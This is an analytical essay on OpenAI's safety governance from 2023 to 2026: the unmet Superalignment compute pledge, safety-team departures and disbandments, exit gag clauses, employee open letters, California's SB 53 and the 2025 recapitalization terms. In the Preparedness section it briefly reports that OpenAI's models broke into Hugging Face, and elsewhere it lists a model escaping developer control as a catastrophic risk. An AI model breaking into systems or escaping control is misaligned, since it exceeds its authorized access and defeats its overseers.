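The largest total is fifteen times the smallest. The last reading fits the team's plan fairly well, even though it sounds like an excuse, because the automated researcher would need most of the chips once it existed.

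The sentence also left open who would get the computing power. OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and added that it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore count chips that other teams used for related work toward the pledge, and it could disband Superalignment without formally breaking the pledge. As Cyert and March would have expected, the vagueness postponed an argument with everyone else who wanted the chips.

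### Who controlled the chips

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a share of a budget that the company reset every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known inside OpenAI as flex compute, but these sources said that the leadership routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, Sutskever's main source against Altman, took part in the decisions. If that is right, Murati and Sutskever could be allies against Altman while disagreeing over computing power.

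*The New Yorker* later put the team's share at 1–2%, as summarized in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. So low a share in the first year fits only the reading in the table that leaves nearly everything to the last year, and OpenAI disbanded the team before its first year was out. The low figure doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, but if the company had meant to deliver most of the chips in 2026 or 2027, it would presumably have told the team, and Kahn's source said that it did not.

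Kahn's sources were all anonymous, and people familiar with a team are likely to sympathize with it. Leike supported their account on the record, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing the models under development than on theory about future ones. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes give no figure for the team's computing power.

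Their reply suggests a defense based on the single-actor model. OpenAI may have concluded that research on hypothetical systems taught it less than tests on real ones and moved its resources accordingly, as a sensible person would. Its four-year promise, made in 2023, was a bet on one research program. The team did publish results, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the leadership may have found them less promising than the team did. However, nobody announced a change of plan, and OpenAI let the promise stand while, by these accounts, it refused the requests that would have fulfilled it.

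Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that access to chips got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while one said that the team had been short of chips from the start. If its requests failed only after November, the likeliest explanation is that the team lost out because Sutskever had. If they failed from the beginning, the promise was already weak when Sutskever, who had helped make it, was chief scientist and a board member. Both may be true, since a team already short of chips could easily have lost more when it lost his protection. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, and the sources said that nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue successfully for its budget.

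### The 2024 departures and the price of speaking

Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. On Friday 17 May, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He had disagreed with the leadership until he reached a "breaking point." Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, summarized his complaint as a failure to give Superalignment, which was supposed to act as a check on the researchers building the models, enough resources and enough say over the company's work. Goldman (2024) reported that Leike ended by telling the staff that they could "ship" the cultural change OpenAI needed and that he was counting on them.

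Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher who had quit, told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI." Vox then reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Those who refused lost their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. OpenAI could also take back the equity of anyone who signed and then broke the agreement, or even acknowledged that it existed.

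In Hirschman's terms, the agreement penalized employees for combining exit with voice. Employees could keep their shares if they stayed and complained internally, or if they left quietly. Only those who left and explained why risked losing them, and outsiders could learn the most from those people. Because the clause also prohibited disclosing its own existence, new recruits were unlikely to hear about it. It probably also weakened the evidence on the 20% pledge, since some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for fear of losing equity.

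Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was already correcting its exit paperwork, and that former employees who were worried about what they had signed could come to him to have it changed. The company withdrew the terms. His statement that it had never enforced them may well be accurate, but the threat of losing equity could have influenced employees without being enforced.

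Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October, and the company disbanded the team when he left. The team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for advanced AI. Brundage is hard to class as an opponent of Altman, because he was an early signer of the letter demanding Altman's return.

### Whether so many departures are unusual

Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (August 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who worked on AGI safety had left. OpenAI pointed to its track record and agreed that the subject needed rigorous debate. The estimate depends on whom Kokotajlo himself counted as working on AGI safety, as opposed to making current products safe. Kahn had counted at least six departures from various safety teams besides Leike and Sutskever, but did not say how many people those teams employed.

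Even a reliable figure for the share of safety staff who left would mean little without the departure rate for everyone else. Skilled AI researchers change jobs often, and OpenAI was growing and reorganizing quickly. If a quarter of all its researchers had left over the same months, Kokotajlo's half should be compared with that quarter. Murati and two senior researchers announced their departures on a single day in September 2024, and one of them, Barret Zoph, later came back. Within about a month in the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, who had stepped back for health reasons. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quoted a source who called the executive departures a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, found no sign that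 anyone had lost a job in that summer's reorganization of safety work. A list of only the safety staff who left in those months can make ordinary turnover look like a purge.

A normal departure rate explains much of the 2026 turnover, but it explains the May 2024 departures less well. Leike and Kokotajlo both gave safety reasons for leaving. Normal turnover also doesn't explain why OpenAI broke up the team when its leaders left, because a company that wants to keep a department replaces its head.

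### Where the safety teams went

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the remaining members of Superalignment, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. It defended the change as a way to bring them into its research organization instead of keeping them apart. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that defense seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people training a model can see problems early and may get to use the larger group's chips. But their requests now compete with other research for one manager's budget, and people outside that manager's office may never learn which requests were denied.

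In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Its work was different from the Superalignment team's and much less technical, although Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* treated it as that team's successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that early in 2026 the company disbanded the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist." He resigned that July.

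Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left days after Achiam, following a reorganization in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told the safety teams to report to Mia Glaese, whose title expanded to vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader twice in less than two years. Glaese had been the head of alignment, so the company could fairly say that it had given a safety researcher more authority. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis.

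OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed safeguards. By 2025, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stopped leading the team and become an intern on a healthcare team. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article in the newsletter *Obsolete*, reported a spokesperson's statement that the company had moved "all governance" to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and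 chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, its head of safety.

In both accounts, senior staff in separate teams now handle separate risks. The accounts differ on whether people who share a boss are a team. Constantin, who admitted that she should have sought OpenAI's comment before publishing, thought the important change was that no single team had an overview of the risks. Jain could still put that overview together, though she has many other duties, and Agarwal left OpenAI that same July. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed to work on the risks of self-improving AI.

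That last detail comes from an Italian news report, Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, which called Preparedness the third safety team to disappear in two years, though it had just named three earlier ones. Counting dissolved teams is also a poor guide because it gives the seven people on Mission Alignment the same weight as the 25 or so on Superalignment, and doesn't show how much work continued under another name. In all four cases, most of the staff kept their jobs while their old team lost its separate place on the organization chart. Allison's account of routine suggests why this matters. A team with its own name, head and budget requests resources every quarter as part of its job. Once OpenAI has spread the same people over several departments, those requests are no longer routine and depend on someone deciding to make them.

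### What the departures achieved

Superalignment seems to fit Hirschman's warning about losing the best critics first. OpenAI dissolved the team within days of its leaders' departure, and lost the two people who could most credibly have reminded it of its 20% compute pledge. But Sutskever and Leike had lost most of their influence over those who controlled the chips before they left. Sutskever had no access to the team's work after November, and the leadership was already refusing Leike's requests.

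The departures drew public attention, with uneven results. Vox's reporting on OpenAI's exit terms brought an apology and new paperwork within days. The reporting on the 20% computing pledge brought no documented increase in chips. The exit terms were easy to change and embarrassing to defend, and any former employee could check whether OpenAI had changed them. Computing power is expensive, other teams wanted it, and outsiders can't see how a company divides it. Resignations probably do most to change practices that a company can easily drop and outsiders can monitor. Some former employees later used the Right to Warn letter of June 2024 to ask for a protected way to speak.

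In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together and got most of what they wanted before carrying out the threat. The 25 or so people remaining on Superalignment equaled about 3% of that workforce, and those who left OpenAI over safety mostly did so one at a time, after their arguments had failed. An unexpected resignation cannot work as a threat and can only inform people afterwards. The same was true of later cases, such as David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in 2026. The safety researchers whom the company dismissed that autumn never had the choice to resign.

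The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 had been in dispute with Altman since at least 2019, when OpenAI made its first deal with Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who led much of the research, had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands, according to a passage from *The New Yorker*'s investigation that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. The top demand concerned a clause in OpenAI's charter that promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, which would have made the clause nearly useless. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed even after Amodei had read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

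This account gives one side of the story and draws largely on the notes of Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main competitor. Sutskever's memo described a different dispute, over who would run OpenAI's research. Someone who believes that the leaders will break their promises has good reason to want their jobs, so a dispute over safety can easily also be a struggle for control.

Amodei left with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and they raised their own money to start Anthropic, so they no longer had to ask OpenAI for chips. By November 2023 Anthropic was important enough for OpenAI's directors to discuss a merger under Anthropic's leaders. Internal memos to Altman were unlikely to have led to that. Anthropic also gave later dissenters somewhere to go. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and Leike both moved there in 2024.

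When Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI lost people who would have argued for caution from within. Their departure may also have hurt everyone else, because Anthropic became another competing frontier developer for a company like Karnofsky's Magma to worry about before it slows down. Anthropic's founders could answer that a careful competitor is better than a careless one, and that other companies would have raced without them. Founding a new company also did not end the disagreement over how fast to go. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

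## Employee open letters from 2018 to 2026

More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier," including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic two months later. A joint letter requires each signatory to give up far less than resigning does, and it shows the employer how many people might leave together. In November 2023, such a letter helped bring back OpenAI's chief executive within about a day. Other letters since 2018 have achieved much less, and the number of signatures explains little of the difference.

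### Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. In the spring of 2018, Google employees petitioned their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Gizmodo reported 3,100 signatories out of more than 70,000 people at Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that the total later reached about 4,000 and that at least 12 people resigned. Academics, including Casilli (2018) in *An open letter to tell Google*, wrote in support.

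In June 2018 Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons but, as Casilli pointed out, said it would still work with the military. It let the Maven contract expire in March 2019, and other companies took over the work. The petitioners therefore got the end of the contract but a narrower policy than they had asked for. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, and a blog post co-written by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited global competition over AI as the reason. Cyert and March's theory would predict such a change as competition grew.

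Google also made the next petition harder to organize by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to a former employee who had resigned over Maven (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

### A right to warn, 2024

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, had much less bargaining power behind it. Its 13 signatories were 11 current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Eight had already left their companies, and the four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. The former employees had no labor to withhold, and OpenAI couldn't bargain with employees it couldn't identify.

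They argued that employees were among the few people able to hold AI companies to account, because governments did not yet oversee them effectively. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested financial benefits.
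2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. It will let them raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

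The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first.

Critics wanted the signatories to describe the dangers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. CASMI, a machine-safety center at Northwestern University, complained in *The Open Letter* that they had written about legal agreements when they should have warned people about AI. This criticism seems a little unfair, since the signatories were complaining that such agreements kept them from giving details. Speaking could also be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers.

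OpenAI replied that it welcomed rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. It had withdrawn its exit terms the month before the letter, so the letter did not cause that change. Saunders, another signatory, objected in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the company still had not said whether it might bar its critics from selling their shares. Such a bar would matter a great deal at a private company, where employees excluded from company-approved sales may have no other way to sell. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind is known to have adopted all four principles.

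### What California's law took from the letter

California legislators met some of the letters' demands with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers may not use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They also may not punish those employees for such reports. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or correct the problem. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to its officers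 and directors at least quarterly. An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees.

SB 53's anonymous channel comes closest to what the 2024 signatories wanted, but it sends reports only to the company, while they had asked for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent body. The act restricts gag clauses only where they would block a protected report. OpenAI's old exit agreement would probably have been unlawful if the company had used it to stop a safety researcher from writing to the attorney general. But the act gives nobody a right to criticize an employer in public or to go to a newspaper when the internal channel fails, both of which were among the letter's main demands.

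The act also protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who discovers a danger may not be covered. Its definition of a covered employee doesn't mention contractors or former employees, and former employees made up most of the 2024 signatories. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

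Some lawyers think older law already offers more protection. According to the Whistleblowers Blog, Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers, argued after the 2024 letter that public policy exceptions in about 45 states, including California, should protect an AI employee with a valid concern about a catastrophe, even if nobody has broken the law. He may be right, but an employee with most of her savings in company shares would want a court to confirm this before relying on it.

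### Military use, 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let the armed forces use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Trump administration canceled Anthropic's contracts and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had previously used only for foreign companies.

In February, staff of Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided," urging their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing those two uses. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories at OpenAI and 175 at Google soon after publication, and those counts later grew to roughly 100 and 800. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against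 the government (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). More than 100 of Google's AI staff had also written to Dean, asking for the same limits on Google's model, Gemini. He had already spoken up for Anthropic's position, but Google went on negotiating the kind of contract that Anthropic had refused.

OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's talks breaking down. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologized for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The staff protest, the resignation and the boycott came at about the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell which of them prompted his response.

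Google staff tried again on 27 April with a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google could not see how its models were used on networks cut off from the internet, so a promise about surveillance or weapons would mean little there. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600 signatories, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. The next day Google confirmed that it had signed a deal for "any lawful government purpose," as The Next Web reported. The contract states that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, judged Google's contract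 more permissive than the small part of OpenAI's contract that OpenAI had published. Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Many of his colleagues had not heard of it, since Google never clearly announced that it was negotiating. The company called the agreement an amendment to an existing contract. If it was, Allison's account of routine may explain some of what happened, because an amendment needs fewer decisions than a new partnership and gives objectors fewer chances to step in.

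Yet Google had withdrawn in February from a $100 million contest to build drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The review was part of the company's procedure and could affect a specific project before Google committed to it, while the letter reached Pichai when the deal was nearly done.

### "Pacing the Frontier," July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They said competitive pressure kept each company from slowing down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

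akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that evening. It had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,386. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394 and credited Wang with coining the term "pacing."

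The letter mainly put pressure on the government, and the signatories' employers in effect joined in, so management had little to resist. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

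The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed about a good deal. One OpenAI researcher feared every path without a negotiated slowdown soon, while an OpenAI roboticist wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. An Anthropic engineer didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording for being ambiguous enough that people with such different views could sign the same sentence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, thought the same vagueness softened the truth. Both may be right, since a vaguer request attracts more signatures but commits each signatory to less.

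The July statement's influence on government is hard to trace. In September the state lawmakers behind three frontier AI safety laws urged developers to work together on pacing, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. Employees had instead asked the government to coordinate the companies, which could not slow down alone. Amodei also called for pacing in a September essay, but he had already signed the July statement, so it is very unlikely to have persuaded him.

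### Why some letters worked

| Letter | Signatories and share of staff | Demand | What they could withhold | Answer and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven petition, 2018 | About 4,000, or 6% of Alphabet | End the contract and never build warfare technology | Labor; at least 12 resigned | Contract lapsed; weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13, five of them current staff; under 1% of OpenAI | Freedom to report and criticize risks | Almost nothing | OpenAI cited its hotline; California later met part of the demand |
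| "We Will Not Be Divided," February 2026 | Nearly 900; about 1% of OpenAI and under 0.5% of Alphabet | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Labor, without a joint threat to leave | OpenAI signed a deal, then promised to renegotiate parts |
| Google staff to Pichai, April 2026 | Over 600, or about 0.3% of Alphabet | Refuse all classified work | Labor, without a joint threat to leave | Google confirmed the deal the next day |
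| "Pacing the Frontier," July 2026 | 1,386; at launch about 10% of Anthropic and 3% of OpenAI | Government tools for a joint slowdown | Nothing the government needed at once | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) surveyed six years of such campaigns and attributed their successes to AI researchers' coherent shared culture and to the bargaining power they had because companies were competing for a small supply of them. Belfield warned that neither condition was certain to last. The Google cases fit his account fairly well. By 2026 layoffs had made Google's staff more cautious, and employees told Nolan that automation was making internal resistance harder. But some of the people who signed in April were senior DeepMind researchers whom Google could not easily replace, so being hard to replace was not enough without the company also believing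 that they would leave.

Giving in to employees had also become more expensive by 2026. If replacing an engineer costs Google $500,000, the 12 resignations of 2018 cost it $6 million, about as much as the Maven contract, which The Next Web valued at a few million dollars. Pentagon deals in 2026 were worth up to $200 million each. At the same replacement cost, 400 people, about two thirds of those who signed in April, would have had to leave to match a contract of that size. The comparison is crude, because a contract's profit is smaller than its price and in both years Google may have hoped that larger contracts would follow. It also leaves out the government's power to punish a company that refuses, which Anthropic's blacklisting had just demonstrated. Google could also argue that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, which it couldn't do in 2018.

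The letters that management welcomed fared best. In 2023 OpenAI's staff called for the return of a chief executive whom investors and Microsoft also wanted back. In 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" won the endorsement of two companies whose leaders had their own reasons to ask for rules that would bind their competitors. These letters show that staff can strengthen one side in a dispute among powerful people. The Maven petition is the best evidence that staff can change a decision that management wants to keep, though the contract involved was small.

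Former employees who sign can speak more freely, but the company can question their motives. When former OpenAI employees wrote to California's attorney general in 2025 to oppose the company's change of corporate form, their group stressed that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed worked at Anthropic, Goldman reported. Current employees are harder to dismiss on such grounds. But a third of those who signed Google's April letter withheld their names for fear of retaliation, so their managers could not negotiate with them or know which employees they might lose.

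*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) identifies three grounds on which workers claim a say over a system: being subject to it, having made it, or knowing it from close up. Google's petitioners relied mainly on having made the technology, which gave them a moral claim but gave Pichai no new information. The 2024 signatories relied on what they knew, which their employer could stop them from disclosing.

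### Whom the signatures represent

Managers often object that a letter measures the most vocal employees and not the workforce. The share of staff who sign a letter is the share who agree with it multiplied by the fraction of those who sign. The 3.3% of OpenAI staff who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" at its launch could mean that 66% agreed and one in twenty of them signed, or that 10% agreed and one in three of them signed. The low count therefore does not show whether the other 97% agreed.

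The percentages are also rough. They come from a tally by Andrew Trask that TheZvi reproduced, which used LinkedIn staff counts and gave Google and DeepMind together 1.9%, or 199 signatories out of 10,219 people. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so that count leaves out most of them, yet the signatories include people in Google's cloud business. If all Google employees were counted, the share would be about 0.1%. TheZvi thought that the organizers had concentrated on well-known researchers, and far more than 4% of the biggest names did sign. Their prominence makes the letter more credible on technical questions but the list less representative of employee opinion.

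Comparisons between companies have a different problem, because *s* depends on the personal consequences of signing. Anthropic's share was three times OpenAI's, which may be because its staff were more worried or because they found it easy to sign something their chief executive had signed. Pressure to sign can also raise *s*, as Toner believed it had at OpenAI in 2023. About a quarter of the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories at launch, 267 people, kept their names off the public list even though their companies' leaders had signed.

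## Investors and OpenAI's change of corporate form

Employees who object to a decision often hear of it late. Investors can make their demands earlier, because a company that needs their money has to agree to their terms to get it. OpenAI's investors have never elected its board, but by October 2025 they had got the company to drop the limit on their profits. For several months, it also looked as though the nonprofit would lose control of the company.

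### Influence without board seats

An investor can make each instalment of funding conditional on the company taking a particular action by a set date. The investor then needs no vote on that action, because the directors will approve it themselves if refusing would leave a budget shortfall.

Suppliers of chips and cloud services influence OpenAI in a different way. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI had committed to spending $1.4 trillion on data centers by 2033 but had raised only about $64 billion so far. According to IFR, a capital markets news service, Altman managed this through deals that left suppliers to raise the financing upfront. Some suppliers are also investors. Business Today (2026) listed Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia among the backers of a $122 billion round that year, so part of the money could return to them as payment for chips and computing power.

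OpenAI and Oracle, which supplies it with data centers, depend on each other. By November 2026, Oracle had raised $40 billion in two steps and said its contract with OpenAI was fully funded. Investors paid $116 a share in the second step, and days later the shares closed at $101.17 (ABC Money, *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise*, 2026). Because Oracle borrowed and sold shares to serve this one large customer, cutting OpenAI off would hurt it, as would a slowdown at OpenAI that reduced its need for capacity.

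### The profit cap

Under the cap that OpenAI set in 2019, the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put into its for-profit subsidiary, and the nonprofit would get the rest. For example, an investor who paid $10 million for 1% of the company could receive at most $1 billion, which the stake would be worth once the company reached a value of $100 billion. Above that value the investor gained nothing more, and so had no financial reason to favor extra risk in pursuit of further growth. At a company value of $500 billion, the stake would have been worth $5 billion without the cap, so $4 billion would have gone to the nonprofit instead (ignoring later share issues, which would have shrunk the 1%).

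The 2019 rules also barred directors with a financial stake from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The structure gave investors no power to remove directors.

### Two deadlines and a reversal

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from Thrive, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and others, at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, these investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a conventional for-profit company within two years.

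On 31 March 2025 OpenAI announced a much larger round, of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. According to SoftBank's announcement, the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025, a reduction three times the size of the 2024 round. OpenAI had explained in December 2024 that investors putting in such sums wanted ordinary shares.

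Besides introducing ordinary shares, OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI operates. By January 2025 he was asking how the company would move assets out of its charity, as The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported. In April a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned him to act.

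On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and that the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Jennings's office credited the reversal to pressure from her and Bonta. OpenAI gave a similar account in milder terms, saying it had decided after talks with both offices and with civic leaders. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about its charitable work.

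SoftBank paid the full amount by the end of December 2025, although the nonprofit still appointed the board. Outsiders can't tell whether SoftBank had only needed the cap removed, and OpenAI's management wanted to be free of the nonprofit for its own reasons, or whether SoftBank would have liked the nonprofit gone and settled for less. Either way, OpenAI could meet the condition without the most controversial part of its first plan.

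### What each party received

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalization, which exchanged the old capped claims for ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) valued at $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, worth $135 billion, and employees and other investors, including SoftBank, held the remaining 47% or so. The Foundation also got a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The warrant partly replaces the old cap by giving the Foundation more if the company is extremely successful.

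OpenAI had to bargain for Microsoft's agreement because the new structure would change Microsoft's rights. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first.

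Jennings had hired the investment bank Moelis to examine whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price. Bonta's agreement not to object depended on the terms being financially fair to the nonprofit and on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete.

### The attorneys general's terms

The two attorneys general obtained similar commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed and a San Francisco court can enforce, is the more detailed text. The table lists the main powers and their limits.

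| Power | Who holds it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint every director of the for-profit company | Foundation's board | Lasts while the Foundation keeps its special Class N shares, which it may choose to give up |
| Remove those directors | Foundation's board | Neither state's text calls this power exclusive, as both do for appointments |
| Approve a sale of the company, a change to its mission, or most new shares that carry votes on directors | Foundation's board | Does not mention borrowing, ordinary fundraising or computing contracts |
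| Require safeguards, up to halting a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Does not mention halting a training run |
| Attend all board and committee meetings of the for-profit company | The committee's chair | No vote |
| Receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission | California's attorney general | A warning, with no veto attached |

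The most unusual term requires directors of the for-profit company to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, directors could weigh both. Even under this term, a director could argue that OpenAI needs money to pursue its mission, so a delay that frightens investors is bad for the mission. OpenAI's executives used a similar argument against the old board in 2023.

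The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its power over training is less clear. Both states let it review the development of models, but the strongest measure in either text is halting a release. This matters because a dangerous model can do harm inside a company before any release. If the committee wanted to stop a training run, it might first have to establish that it has the power to do so.

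Overlapping boards are another weakness. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the for-profit board. The others may sit on both, and would then supervise their own decisions. California requires them to take annual training on which duties they owe to whom. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory," since nothing showed that it had ever made the business follow its values. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also thought the for-profit company could end up making the decisions.

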